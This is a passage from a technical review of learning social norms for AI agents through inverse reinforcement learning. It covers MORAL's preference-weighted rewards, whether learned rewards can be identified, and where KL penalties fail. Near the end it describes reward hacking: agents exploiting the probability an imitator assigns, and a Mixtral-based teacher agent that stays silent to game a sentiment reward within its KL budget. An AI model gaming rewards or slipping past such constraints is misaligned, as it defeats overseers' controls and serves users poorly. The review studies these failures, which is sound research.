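Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, also started from recordings of people, but extracted explicit principles instead of a reward. They recorded 96 participants in 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each tries to cross a junction first. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50 points. A collision resets both scores to zero, then deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

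Yang and colleagues compared successful rounds with unsuccessful ones and identified three principles. In successful rounds, it becomes clear early who will cross first. One player claims priority while the other yields, instead of both racing or both holding back. The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

They tested these principles in the prompts of five language models, mostly lightweight versions such as GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the prompt only described the game, four of the five had a higher estimated probability of collision than human players. The fifth was safer but crossed first less often. A prompt that put avoiding collisions first made the models too timid. When the prompt included the three principles, three models had a lower estimated collision probability than people while crossing first about as often. A network trained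 on the human rounds produced these estimates, and the models were responding to recorded opponents who couldn't adapt.

Yang and colleagues then trained small, fast policies on the models' behaviour and had them play against people in real time. The policies with the three principles achieved a total score nearly four times the baseline strategy's and 43% higher than that of two people playing each other. This is stronger evidence about coordination than the pedestrian replays, because the people could react.

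The comparison of prompts doesn't test Yang and colleagues' claim that demonstrations and optimised rewards alone can't fully reveal social norms, because none of the prompts included a reward inferred from demonstrations. But Yang and colleagues did use information that Peschl's method lacks. They learned from collisions and hesitation as well as from success, whereas Peschl assumes that every demonstration satisfies the norms. To learn from failures, they needed a score that separated good rounds from bad ones. For a norm that nobody has written down, such a score may be as hard to specify as the missing reward.

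## Who sets the weight on the norms, and what if demonstrators disagree?

Peschl trained the warehouse robot at several norm weights and compared the results. A designer who wants a particular balance between the job and the norms can't work out the weight λ in advance, because the right value depends on the scale of a learned reward that nobody chose. A second demonstrator makes this harder, because each person's learned reward needs its own weight if, for example, one stops to help everyone they meet and the other cleans up rubbish instead. Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (*MORAL*; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) finds the weights by asking a person to compare pairs of trajectories.

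### Learning the weights from comparisons

MORAL first runs AIRL separately on each expert's demonstrations to learn one reward fᵢ per expert. The designer can add a hand-written task reward. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of these rewards, and the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights w instead of fixing them. At the start, all non-negative weight vectors with length ‖w‖ ≤ 1 are equally probable.

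The agent trains with PPO on the average reward under this distribution. At intervals, a person sees two trajectories from the agent's recent experience and picks the better one. The model of the person's answer is that they prefer τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

exp(w·r(τ₁)) / [exp(w·r(τ₁)) + exp(w·r(τ₂))]

where r(τ) lists the trajectory's total under each reward. Bayes' theorem then makes the weights that predicted the answer more probable, and training continues with the new average.

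Suppose there is one task reward and one learned reward, and the norm weight is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Trajectory A earns four points of learned reward and no task reward, and trajectory B earns four points of task reward and no learned reward. A person would prefer A 92% of the time if their norm weight were 0.8, 50% of the time if it were 0.5, and 8% of the time if it were 0.2. If the person picks A, the probabilities of weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 become 61%, 33% and 6%, and the average norm weight rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

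The algorithm tries to choose pairs of trajectories for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. It scores each pair by how much the less informative answer would rule out, so the score is low if nearly all the weights predict the same answer. With the formula above, however, two identical trajectories would get the highest possible score, because every weight gives each answer a probability of one half, even though the answer would provide no information about the weights. Peschl's thesis replaces the formula with min(1, exp(w·[r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)])) for updating the weights. If the score uses this version too, pairs of identical trajectories score zero.

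Peschl prefers comparisons to asking for the weights directly because a person can't interpret a learned reward well enough to say how much weight it should have. But the comparisons only cover behaviour the agent has recently tried. If the agent settles early on one way of acting, the person may never see the alternative they would have chosen.

### The policy closest to several experts

With one expert, maximising the learned reward plus causal entropy minimises the divergence from that expert's norm distribution. A theorem in the MORAL paper extends this to several experts. Let pᵢ be the norm distribution for fᵢ, with partition function Zᵢ. The proof multiplies the single-expert identity for KL(π||pᵢ) by the expert's weight wᵢ and adds over the experts. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the copies of ln π combine into a single one:

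Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π||pᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ln Zᵢ − E_π[Σₜ (Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) − ln π(aₜ|sₜ))]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises the weighted reward plus causal entropy minimises the weighted sum of divergences from the experts. The proof also holds when actions have random outcomes.

In a deterministic world with a fixed start, we can write the answer down. Define

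p*(τ) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(τ)^wᵢ / C, where C is the sum of the products over all trajectories

Substituting this into the weighted sum gives

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π||pᵢ) = KL(π||p*) − ln C

so the best policy follows p*, which is a weighted geometric mean of the experts' distributions. An ordinary mixture, in which the agent picks an expert at random for each episode and imitates them, is a weighted arithmetic mean. The table compares the two when a pair of experts with equal weights choose among three options.

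| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Geometric mean | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take it often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Only expert 1 takes it often | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Only expert 2 takes it often | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The geometric mean of 0.49 and 0.01 is 0.07, and that of 0.50 and 0.50 is 0.50. The three geometric means sum to C = 0.64, and dividing them by C gives the fourth column. The normalised geometric mean has a divergence of 0.45 nats from each expert, compared with 0.64 nats for the mixture. The mixture would be the best policy if the experts' distributions were the first arguments of the divergences.

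Each expert therefore has a partial veto, whose strength depends on their weight. If an expert would do something only once in a million episodes, a weight of 0.5 multiplies its probability by 0.001 before rescaling, while a weight of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.25. A taboo that matters to only one demonstrator in ten would have little effect. The veto also applies to anything an expert rarely did, even if they had no objection to it.

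Peschl's thesis adds a second theorem, that if every expert gives a set of trajectories a low enough probability, then so does the combined policy, whatever the weights. The proof shows that the products become small but does not account for C becoming small too. Suppose a worker has collapsed in an aisle. One expert nearly always passes on the left and the other on the right. Each steps over the worker once in a thousand times and passes on the other expert's side once in a million. With equal weights, the geometric means of the three options are almost the same (about 0.001), so the combined policy steps over the worker a third of the time. A mixture would do so once in a thousand times. The guarantee also requires some behaviour that every expert chooses fairly often. Peschl does describe the theorem as an approximate justification and not a formal criterion, but for a different reason,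 which is that the experts' distributions may not give unsafe behaviour a low enough probability.

### Where training departs from the theorem

In practice, the weights don't have to sum to one. Peschl and colleagues divide each learned reward by the size of the average return that its imitation policy earns, so that rewards from different AIRL runs have similar scales. They give the entropy bonus a weight of 0.25, while Algorithm 1 in their paper uses a discounted return with no entropy term.

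These choices affect how strongly the agent prefers the compromise. If the weights sum to one but the entropy weight is 0.25, the best policy raises the geometric mean to the fourth power before rescaling, which gives the shared option in the table a probability of 99.9%. If the learned rewards are also divided by 50, that probability falls to 37%, close to a uniformly random choice among the three options. Without an entropy bonus, the agent would always take the shared option. The discount factor matters much less, because at 0.999 it reduces the last reward in a 50-step episode by only 5%.

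When a task reward is included, the objective is the weighted task return minus the weighted divergences, as with one demonstrator. This holds only if the entropy weight equals the sum of the experts' weights, which MORAL's training doesn't enforce either. The theorem is a good guide to the kind of compromise the method seeks, but it doesn't determine how closely a trained agent follows the experts.

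### Emergency and Delivery

The Emergency experiment uses a version of the burning warehouse with six lost workers and a fire to put out. Peschl and colleagues learned one reward from 50 synthetic demonstrations. A program then answered the comparison questions by choosing the trajectory that saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the one that spent more time fighting the fire.

They compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which trains a single reward network on comparisons alone. The table gives averages over three training runs.

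| Method | Comparisons | People saved | Steps on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| Preferences alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.32 |

MORAL also needed half as many training steps, six million against twelve million, even counting those for AIRL. But it started with a hand-written reward for fighting the fire and demonstrations of rescuing people, and the other method had neither. According to Peschl's thesis, the comparison needs careful interpretation for this reason. The result is evidence that a few comparisons can set one trade-off when the two rewards are already available.

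Peschl's thesis also varied the number and quality of the answers in this environment. Ten questions were enough for the robot to do both jobs, though it spent less time at the goal than after 25. With five, it mostly rescued people. Replacing up to 30% of the answers with random ones did not significantly change average performance, but it made the results vary more between runs. Selecting the questions instead of asking random ones made little difference, except when Peschl multiplied the task reward by ten. In that case, random questions did worse.

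In the second environment, Delivery, the experts disagree. The agent has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid containing 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. One expert helps people and the other cleans, and both avoid the vases. Each expert was a trained policy that supplied 1,000 demonstrations. The program that answered the questions used a target ratio of tasks and chose whichever trajectory was closer to it.

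With only the two learned rewards, MORAL matched target ratios between about 1:6 and 6:1 fairly closely, and broke almost no vases at any of them. A hand-written reward for deliveries added a third objective. When the target was to help people, deliver packages and clean tiles in the ratio 1:2:3, the agent averaged about 3, 5 and 7. It also broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose, because the delivery reward had no penalty for breaking them.

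In an adversarial test, the program always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases, but the agent still learned to avoid breaking them. Peschl and colleagues present this as a safety property of the two-stage design, provided each learned reward is itself safe. The result follows from the set-up, since both learned rewards penalise broken vases and no weight can be negative. If the delivery reward were among the rewards being weighted, an adversary could do more damage by putting all the weight on deliveries. An adversary can also push every weight towards zero, so that the entropy bonus dominates and the agent acts more randomly. The theorem's condition that the weights sum to one would prevent this, but the algorithm doesn't impose it.

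No person answered a question in either environment. The tests included random errors, but they did not cover how real people get tired, change their minds and notice things that the reward list leaves out.

### Switching between policies

Earlier work combined policies instead of rewards. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, trained one policy to maximise the task reward and another, through IRL, to follow constraints that demonstrators had obeyed. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option gives the highest reward in each situation, then chose which policy acted at each step. They report that in Pac-Man the agent learned to score well, obey the constraints, and mix the two aims.

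With an orchestrator, an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, which isn't possible with a single policy trained on a weighted sum. But if the two policies are deterministic, the orchestrator can't choose an action that is second best for both. Suppose going right is worth 3 for the task and 0 for the norms, going left is worth 0 and 3, and waiting is worth 2 for each. With equal weights, waiting is best, but neither policy would choose it. Peschl found that training a new policy on the combined reward was crucial when there were several experts, because errors in the separate imitation policies accumulated.

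Orchestration also leaves the original question unanswered. The bandit maximises a weighted combination of task reward and constraint reward, and a designer sets the trade-off by hand, as Knoks and Slavkovik discuss in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026).

### Weights that change with the situation

A single fixed weight doesn't suit a norm that matters only in some situations. A household robot should respect privacy when entering a bathroom that may be occupied, but that norm doesn't apply in the kitchen. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues therefore learn one reward for each norm and a function that sets the weights at every step. The weights are non-negative, sum to one, and depend on the agent's state and a separate context. The method fits both the rewards and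 the weighting function to the demonstrations, so no one has to choose λ or answer questions.

Separating the context from the state also saves computation. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 room on its way to the kitchen, serving guests who want something and avoiding those who don't. With ten guests who might each want a drink, a snack or nothing, there are 59,049 contexts. Adding these to the state would turn 225 states into more than 13 million. They instead solve a 225-state problem once for each reward, and the number of rewards grows only in proportion to the number of guests. This works because they assume that the robot's actions don't affect the context. That assumption doesn't fully hold in this example, because serving a drink changes what the guest wants.

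Weights that vary from step to step also complicate the KL interpretation. If the weight on a learned reward changes during an episode, the reward's shaping terms no longer cancel, so the agent could gain reward by entering a state while a norm's weight is high and leaving when it is low. The KL interpretation still holds if each fₖ is exactly the log-probability of an action under norm k's policy, because the objective then penalises the weighted divergence from those policies in every state.

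Guo and colleagues assume the expert decides the priority of every norm. If two demonstrators rank privacy and helpfulness differently in the same bathroom, the fitted weights will fall between their rankings.

### Whose comparisons should count

Peschl connects the weighted sum to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one expert without being worse for another. By Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum of the experts' rewards, under conditions that include a convex set of achievable trade-offs and shared beliefs about how the world works. The theorem supports adding the rewards together, but different weights give different Pareto-optimal policies, and it provides no grounds for choosing among them.

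Equal weights would favour the more predictable demonstrator, because the scale of a learned reward depends on how consistently its demonstrator behaves. Suppose one expert goes left 90% of the time and another goes right 99% of the time. Their equally weighted geometric mean goes right 77% of the time. MORAL's rescaling would increase this bias if AIRL reached its theoretical optimum. Each learned reward would then be the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and the size of its average return would be the expert's entropy, which is 0.325 for the first expert and 0.056 for the second. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the first reward by about 3 and the second by about 18. The comparisons can correct the imbalance, but only if there are enough of them.

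The person who answers the questions therefore has a great deal of power. Many people may contribute demonstrations, but Peschl notes that the final weights still have to come from "some expert (or through a voting mechanism)". Fitting one set of weights to many people's answers is an unsatisfactory way to vote, because the model treats disagreement between people as hesitation. If 60 out of 100 people prefer trajectory A to trajectory B, the best-fitting weights put A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The fit would be the same if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each picked A with a probability of 60%. When people disagree, the resulting compromise may be one that none of them wanted, and those who answer more questions have more influence on it.

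An alternative is to keep the parties' reasons separate. The Jiminy architecture, on which Alcaraz builds, uses arguments from stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement to decide which actions are allowed in a given situation. People can then inspect which argument prevailed. But this approach requires explicit norms, so it doesn't suit the unwritten norms that MORAL is meant for.

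Knoks and Slavkovik object more generally that designers let people train or correct an agent without asking whether their input is suitable moral information. They also distinguish evaluative concepts such as good and better, which come in degrees, from right and wrong, which don't. MORAL's questions are all evaluative, so someone who sees two trajectories that both leave a worker in the fire can say which is better but can't answer that both are unacceptable.

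## Does the learned reward say what the norms are?

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations, and they all define the same penalty in the environment where people gave those demonstrations. Their differences matter when a designer who has learned a reward from considerate people reads it as a list of what they value or reuses it in another building, so both uses are risky.

### What one environment can fix

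Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, never changes which policies are optimal. It doesn't change the soft-optimal policy either. Suppose Q and V solve the soft Bellman equations for f. For the shaped reward, try V(s) − Φ(s) as the new value of each state. An action's value is then

f(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

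The Φ(s′) terms cancel, so Q(s, a) falls by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in a state. The log of the summed exponentials, V(s), also falls by Φ(s), which confirms the guess. The action probabilities exp(Q − V) therefore don't change.

Cao and colleagues worked out the complete set of rewards that fit. For a policy π that gives every action some probability, with known dynamics, a known discount factor and an entropy weight of one, they are

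f(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over next states s′

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v is that reward's soft value function. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries. The policy fixes only 300 of them, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Unlimited demonstrations would still leave 100 numbers free.

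AIRL's unrestricted f equals ln π at the optimum, which is the case v = 0. Every state then has the same value, so an agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues say that many IRL methods tacitly assume such short-sighted demonstrators. That description fits AIRL's unrestricted f but not the 2008 model in a deterministic world, where the backward pass gives states different values.

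Random outcomes add another ambiguity if the reward can depend on where the agent ends up. The rewards for particular next states can then change while each action's average reward stays the same, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the smoke example, a dash was worth 4 if the way was clear and −4 if the robot hit a worker, with equal chances. A reward of zero for both outcomes has the same average, so people with either reward would dash 27% of the time, and we can't tell from their behaviour whether they mind hitting anyone. If the smoke thickened until nine dashes in ten ended in a collision, people with the first reward would dash 1.5% of the time, while people with the second would still dash 27%.

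Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Peschl's penalty meets this condition as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Apart from a constant, the penalty depends only on how far the agent's action probabilities are from those of the soft-optimal policy π*, and all the rewards that fit share π*. Adding a task reward r₀ doesn't change this, because the objective contains only r₀ and π*. So the robot can use any of these rewards in the original warehouse.

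### A door that locks

Different rewards can fit the same behaviour, even in a world with only two tiles. One tile is beside an injured worker and the other is by the door. At each step, people choose which tile to be on next, and they choose the worker's tile 80% of the time, wherever they are. With γ = 0.9, two simple rewards fit this behaviour. The first gives ln 4, or 1.386 points, for each choice to go to the worker or stay there. The second gives 1.540 points for each step that begins beside the worker, whatever the person does next.

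The first reward equals the second plus a shaping term whose potential Φ is 1.540 on the worker's tile and zero by the door. The first reward also equals AIRL's ln π plus a constant. A reader would infer different values from the two rewards, because one rewards deciding to attend to the worker and the other rewards being with the worker. Under both, π* leaves the worker with probability 0.2, so a robot that leaves incurs a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

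Now suppose the robot works in a building where the door locks behind anyone who leaves the worker, so they can't get back. The designer reuses the reward as a table with one number for each state and action.

| | Reward for the choice | Reward for being there |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that π* leaves the worker, original building | 20% | 20% |
| Probability that π* leaves the worker, new building | 20% | 0.05% |
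| Penalty for leaving, new building | 1.61 nats | 7.63 nats |

Under the second reward, the robot gives up every future step beside the worker if it leaves, so π* almost never does. Under the first, it still earns 1.386 points for each attempt to go through the locked door, so it loses nothing by leaving. This happens because the first reward's table is based on the old destinations. Shaping that depends on the tile the robot actually reaches would be harmless in the new building too. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that give the same predictions under one set of transition probabilities can give different predictions under another.

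The state-only form of AIRL would return the second reward, which is correct if people value being with the worker but not if they value the decision to help. The original demonstrations fit both rewards equally well.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues proved that if people with the same reward act in two environments with different discount factors, or with sufficiently different dynamics, at most one reward fits both sets of behaviour, up to a constant. Comparing the two policies gives an equation for each state and action, and the only unknowns are the two value functions.

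The two-tile example meets their condition. If people had a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, they would choose the worker's tile 80% of the time under the first reward and 68% under the second. About 50 observed choices would be enough to see the difference with reasonable confidence. With a discount factor of 0.89, the figures would be 80% and 79.75%, and seeing the difference would take about 100,000 choices. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies matter much more when the environments are nearly alike.

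A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor, because people have less future to consider as it approaches. Kim et al. showed in 2021 that a deadline can identify the reward in deterministic tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes. In a deterministic world, the reward can be identified if every state is reachable from the start, the start lies on two loops whose lengths have no common factor, and episodes are long enough. The small warehouse grid has loops of two and three steps, which go through the goal tile and back with or without a pause. Episodes of nine steps are long enough there. When episodes last only three steps, the robot never acts on the goal tile after a rescue, so the demonstrations contain no information about rewards there.

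These theorems assume that the observer knows the action probabilities in every state and, for the deadline result, at every step. Peschl had ten demonstrations, and the AIRL classifier received the state of the tiles but not the time, so it couldn't have used the deadline.

Economists often get a unique reward function from a single environment by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust caution that if this assumption is wrong, the learned reward still fits the behaviour perfectly but can produce wrong predictions in other environments. This could happen with norms if we made the natural choice of assuming that waiting always earns zero, because people may object to waiting beside an injured worker.

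Another option is to pick one representative from the set of rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a least-squares rule and gives guarantees for estimating the representative from finite data. More data improves that estimate, but it provides no evidence that people hold this reward rather than another in the set.

### Aims and norms

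Even a perfectly identified reward would combine people's goals with the norms they followed while pursuing them. In *MORAL*'s Emergency experiment, the demonstrator was an agent trained only to save as many people as possible, so the learned reward is an estimate of that agent's goal. It counts as a social norm because the designers called it one and left it out of the robot's task reward.

Peschl's human demonstrators may have gone to the workers out of decency, because somebody had asked them to, or because rescue seemed to be the goal of the task. All three motives would produce the same f. The distinction hardly matters in the warehouse, where the designer wants the robot to rescue people whatever the demonstrators' motives were. It matters when the demonstrators had an unrelated job. Suppose stock pickers earn 3 points for each box they collect and value helping an injured colleague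 at 4 points. If a designer trained a robot on their reward so that it would respect the helping norm, the robot would also collect boxes on its way to call the fire department.

If the designer knows the pickers' aim g, the obvious remedy is to write f = g + n, keep g fixed, and fit only n. Baert and colleagues did something similar when they inferred constraints with the demonstrators' task reward already specified. The result depends on getting g right. If the designer thinks a box is worth 2 points, n still contains 1 point per box, and the robot still has a reason to collect boxes. If the designer thinks it is worth 5, n contains −2 points per box, so the robot avoids boxes as if touching them broke a norm.

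A second remedy doesn't require anyone to write g down. The designer records people with the same aim in a situation where the norm doesn't apply, for instance with a sack lying in the aisle instead of a colleague. Let π₁ and V₁ be the soft-optimal policy and values with the norm, and π₀ and V₀ those without it. Subtracting the two log-policies removes g:

ln π₁(a|s) − ln π₀(a|s) = n(s,a) + γE[W(s′)] − W(s), where W = V₁ − V₀

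Subtracting one group's learned reward from the other's gives the norm reward plus shaping, so the result gives the right penalty in the same environment. Scobee and Sastry used a similar comparison in their obstacle experiment. The subtraction is valid only if both groups have the same aim, dynamics and degree of randomness.

Neither remedy works for the warehouse rescuers, because their aim and the norm are the same thing. Subtracting "reach the workers" from their reward would leave nothing. To learn how much people value a rescue relative to other work, we would need to watch people who had other work to do. The demonstrations don't show the robot's task, so they contain little evidence about how to trade that task off against the norm.

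### People who aren't noisily optimal

The theorems so far assume that people are soft-optimal, meaning they choose better actions exponentially more often. The formula of Cao and colleagues implies that every policy with positive action probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward, whatever discount factor we assume. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't test the assumption if the reward is unrestricted. If people panic and freeze near a fire, the fitted reward will make freezing worthwhile. The penalty would still reproduce their behaviour in the same building, but a designer would be wrong to conclude that people approve of freezing.

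The degree of randomness also varies between situations. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the standard model uses the same randomness setting for every state. They expect taxi drivers, for example, to choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. Their model gives the entropy in each state its own weight μ(s), so the policy is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/μ(s)).

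Ignoring these differences can distort the relative importance of norms. Suppose stopping for an injured worker is worth 2 points more than walking past, but people in smoke are hurried and confused, so μ = 2 and they stop 73% of the time. In a quiet aisle, where μ = 0.5, keeping right is worth 0.5 points more than keeping left, and people also keep right 73% of the time. If neither choice has later consequences, the standard model assigns each norm 1 point, although people care four times as much about stopping for the worker.

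Bui and colleagues learn the weights together with the reward and report better results than earlier algorithms on human and simulated demonstrations. But the weights add another unknown for every state. For any positive weights, replacing ln π(a|s) with μ(s) ln π(a|s) in the formula for rewards that fit gives a reward that fits perfectly. The data can therefore determine the weights only if the model restricts the reward or ties states together through shared features. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists rescaling among the basic ambiguities of IRL for optimal demonstrators. The soft-optimal model removes this ambiguity only when a value for μ is assumed.

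Differences in skill between demonstrators cause further errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the model of noisy choice. Its method takes a stated limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The paper also proves that a maximum-entropy fit can retain an error of fixed size on data for which the new method's error bound is arbitrarily small.

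In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, each demonstrator crossed a 20-by-20 grid knowing only one of its 20 shortcuts. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so zero is perfect. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the error from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. In a second version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. With all 20 demonstrators, the error was 0.002 for their method and 0.330 for maximum entropy.

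Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use a different one of five tools and made dummy calls in place of the others. Their method scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. Maximum entropy did so 32% of the time, worse than the 50% a constant reward would achieve. It did badly because four of the five demonstrators made dummy calls for any given tool, and fitting the pooled data favours whatever is common. Similarly, if five co-workers each followed a different norm and ignored the other four, a KL penalty fitted to all of them would push a robot towards breaking all five norms.

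But someone has to supply the limits. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward, while limits that are too loose exclude very little. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits while monitoring validation performance, but it is hard to see what the designer would validate against when a norm is unwritten.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

Ambiguity can't explain every failure of a learned reward. In an unchanged environment, all the rewards that fit have the same soft-optimal policy, so a new agent trained on any of them should behave like the demonstrators. If it doesn't, either the reward was wrong or the training failed.

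AIRL rewards can fail this test. Peschl and colleagues report in *MORAL* that performance fell when they optimised AIRL rewards again, as Gleave and Habryka had found in 2018. They take this as a sign that the learned rewards are entangled with the states the original agent visited. This probably happens because the classifier trains only on the demonstrations and the agent's own recent episodes. Once the agent behaves well, it stops visiting bad states, so little in the training data keeps their rewards low. A new agent starts out behaving randomly, reaches those states, and may find a high reward there.

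This weakness matters for *MORAL* because the method trains its final agent on frozen AIRL rewards. The agent in the Emergency experiment still saved nearly everyone, so the loss can be tolerable in a small grid. A designer can check for the weakness with little effort by training a fresh agent with the norm weight set to one and comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations before adding any task reward.

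## When does a KL penalty fail to hold behaviour to the norms?

Developers of language models have long used KL penalties to limit the damage from a faulty reward, but the penalties don't always work. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models on a proxy reward and scored them with a second reward, which they treated as the true one. The two rewards agreed closely on the original model's outputs, but as training moved the model away from that starting point, the true score rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it can happen even with a KL penalty. A KL penalty towards a norm distribution can also fail because the reference models people poorly, because the reward has extreme errors, or because small changes in behaviour accumulate.

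### Staying close to an imitator

The norm distribution p_f is only a model of people, fitted to a sample of their behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that an agent can stay close to such a model and still behave unlike the people it models.

The proof needs only a biased coin, such as the choice of whether to press a button. Suppose people never press the button, and an imitator trained on their behaviour presses it 1% of the time. The imitator is a good one, since KL(people||imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent||people) is infinite because the agent sometimes does something that people never do. Lowering the imitator's probability of pressing the button brings KL(people||imitator) closer to zero, but KL(agent||people) stays infinite as long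 as that probability is above zero.

Training an imitator reduces KL(people||imitator), which is an average over what people do, so it only weakly constrains the probabilities the imitator gives to things people don't do. Fitting f by maximum likelihood in a deterministic world reduces KL(people||p_f), so p_f has the same weakness. Because p_f gives every behaviour some probability, an agent can do things no demonstrator would do and still diverge only modestly from p_f.

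If an imitator presses a button with probability 1 in 100, that might be harmless, but a reward for pressing can lead an agent to press it always, with a divergence from the imitator of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that an ideal imitator always allows low-divergence departures like this in new situations. Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable pattern of behaviour and halves a pattern's prior probability for each extra bit in its program.

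Any pattern that fits the demonstrations can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to high-reward behaviour if some event E ever happens. If E has never happened, the original and altered patterns have made identical predictions, so the demonstrations are no evidence against the altered one. Its only disadvantage is the added instruction's length, which can be small because the instruction can describe a search for high-reward actions without listing them. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered patterns together keep at least one part in 2²⁰ (about a million) of the imitator's belief. An agent that waits for E and then switches therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, over its whole life.

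Adding demonstrations helps, but very slowly. As more of the simple events occur in the demonstrations, E has to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving car developers, who keep running into new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

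### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues instead gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

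With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 out of 1, and the agent's silence leaves room for many such replies. The agent used a large share of its budget on the first few silent turns. By then Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained model the better teacher 88.7% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 84.7% against the 10-nat agent.

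Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the agent is probably more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates, even when it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. The evidence comes from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It supports the claim that agents can exploit the probability an imitator assigns to simple behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm that high-reward behaviour is simple in general.

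Staying silent after the first silent turn added little to the KL penalty because the reference model, Mixtral, bases its predictions on the conversation so far. Suppose it gives a silent turn a probability of one in a thousand at first and 90% once the transcript contains one. In a run of twenty silent turns, the first then adds 6.9 nats and the other nineteen add 2.0 nats in total. If Mixtral's predictions did not depend on earlier turns, the twenty turns would add 138 nats.

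Peschl's networks took only the present state of the tiles as input, so one violation wouldn't lower the KL penalty for the next one unless it changed that state. This part of the failure therefore doesn't carry over to the warehouse, but it could return if a designer added history to the state, as norms that depend on the past require. The theorem doesn't carry over directly either, because AIRL fits one neural network instead of averaging over all programs. Simple behaviour therefore has no guaranteed minimum probability under p_f, though its probability could still be high in situations that the demonstrators never faced.

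### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over plausible models of people with the minimum. Suppose three models remain plausible after the demonstrations.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Go right | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
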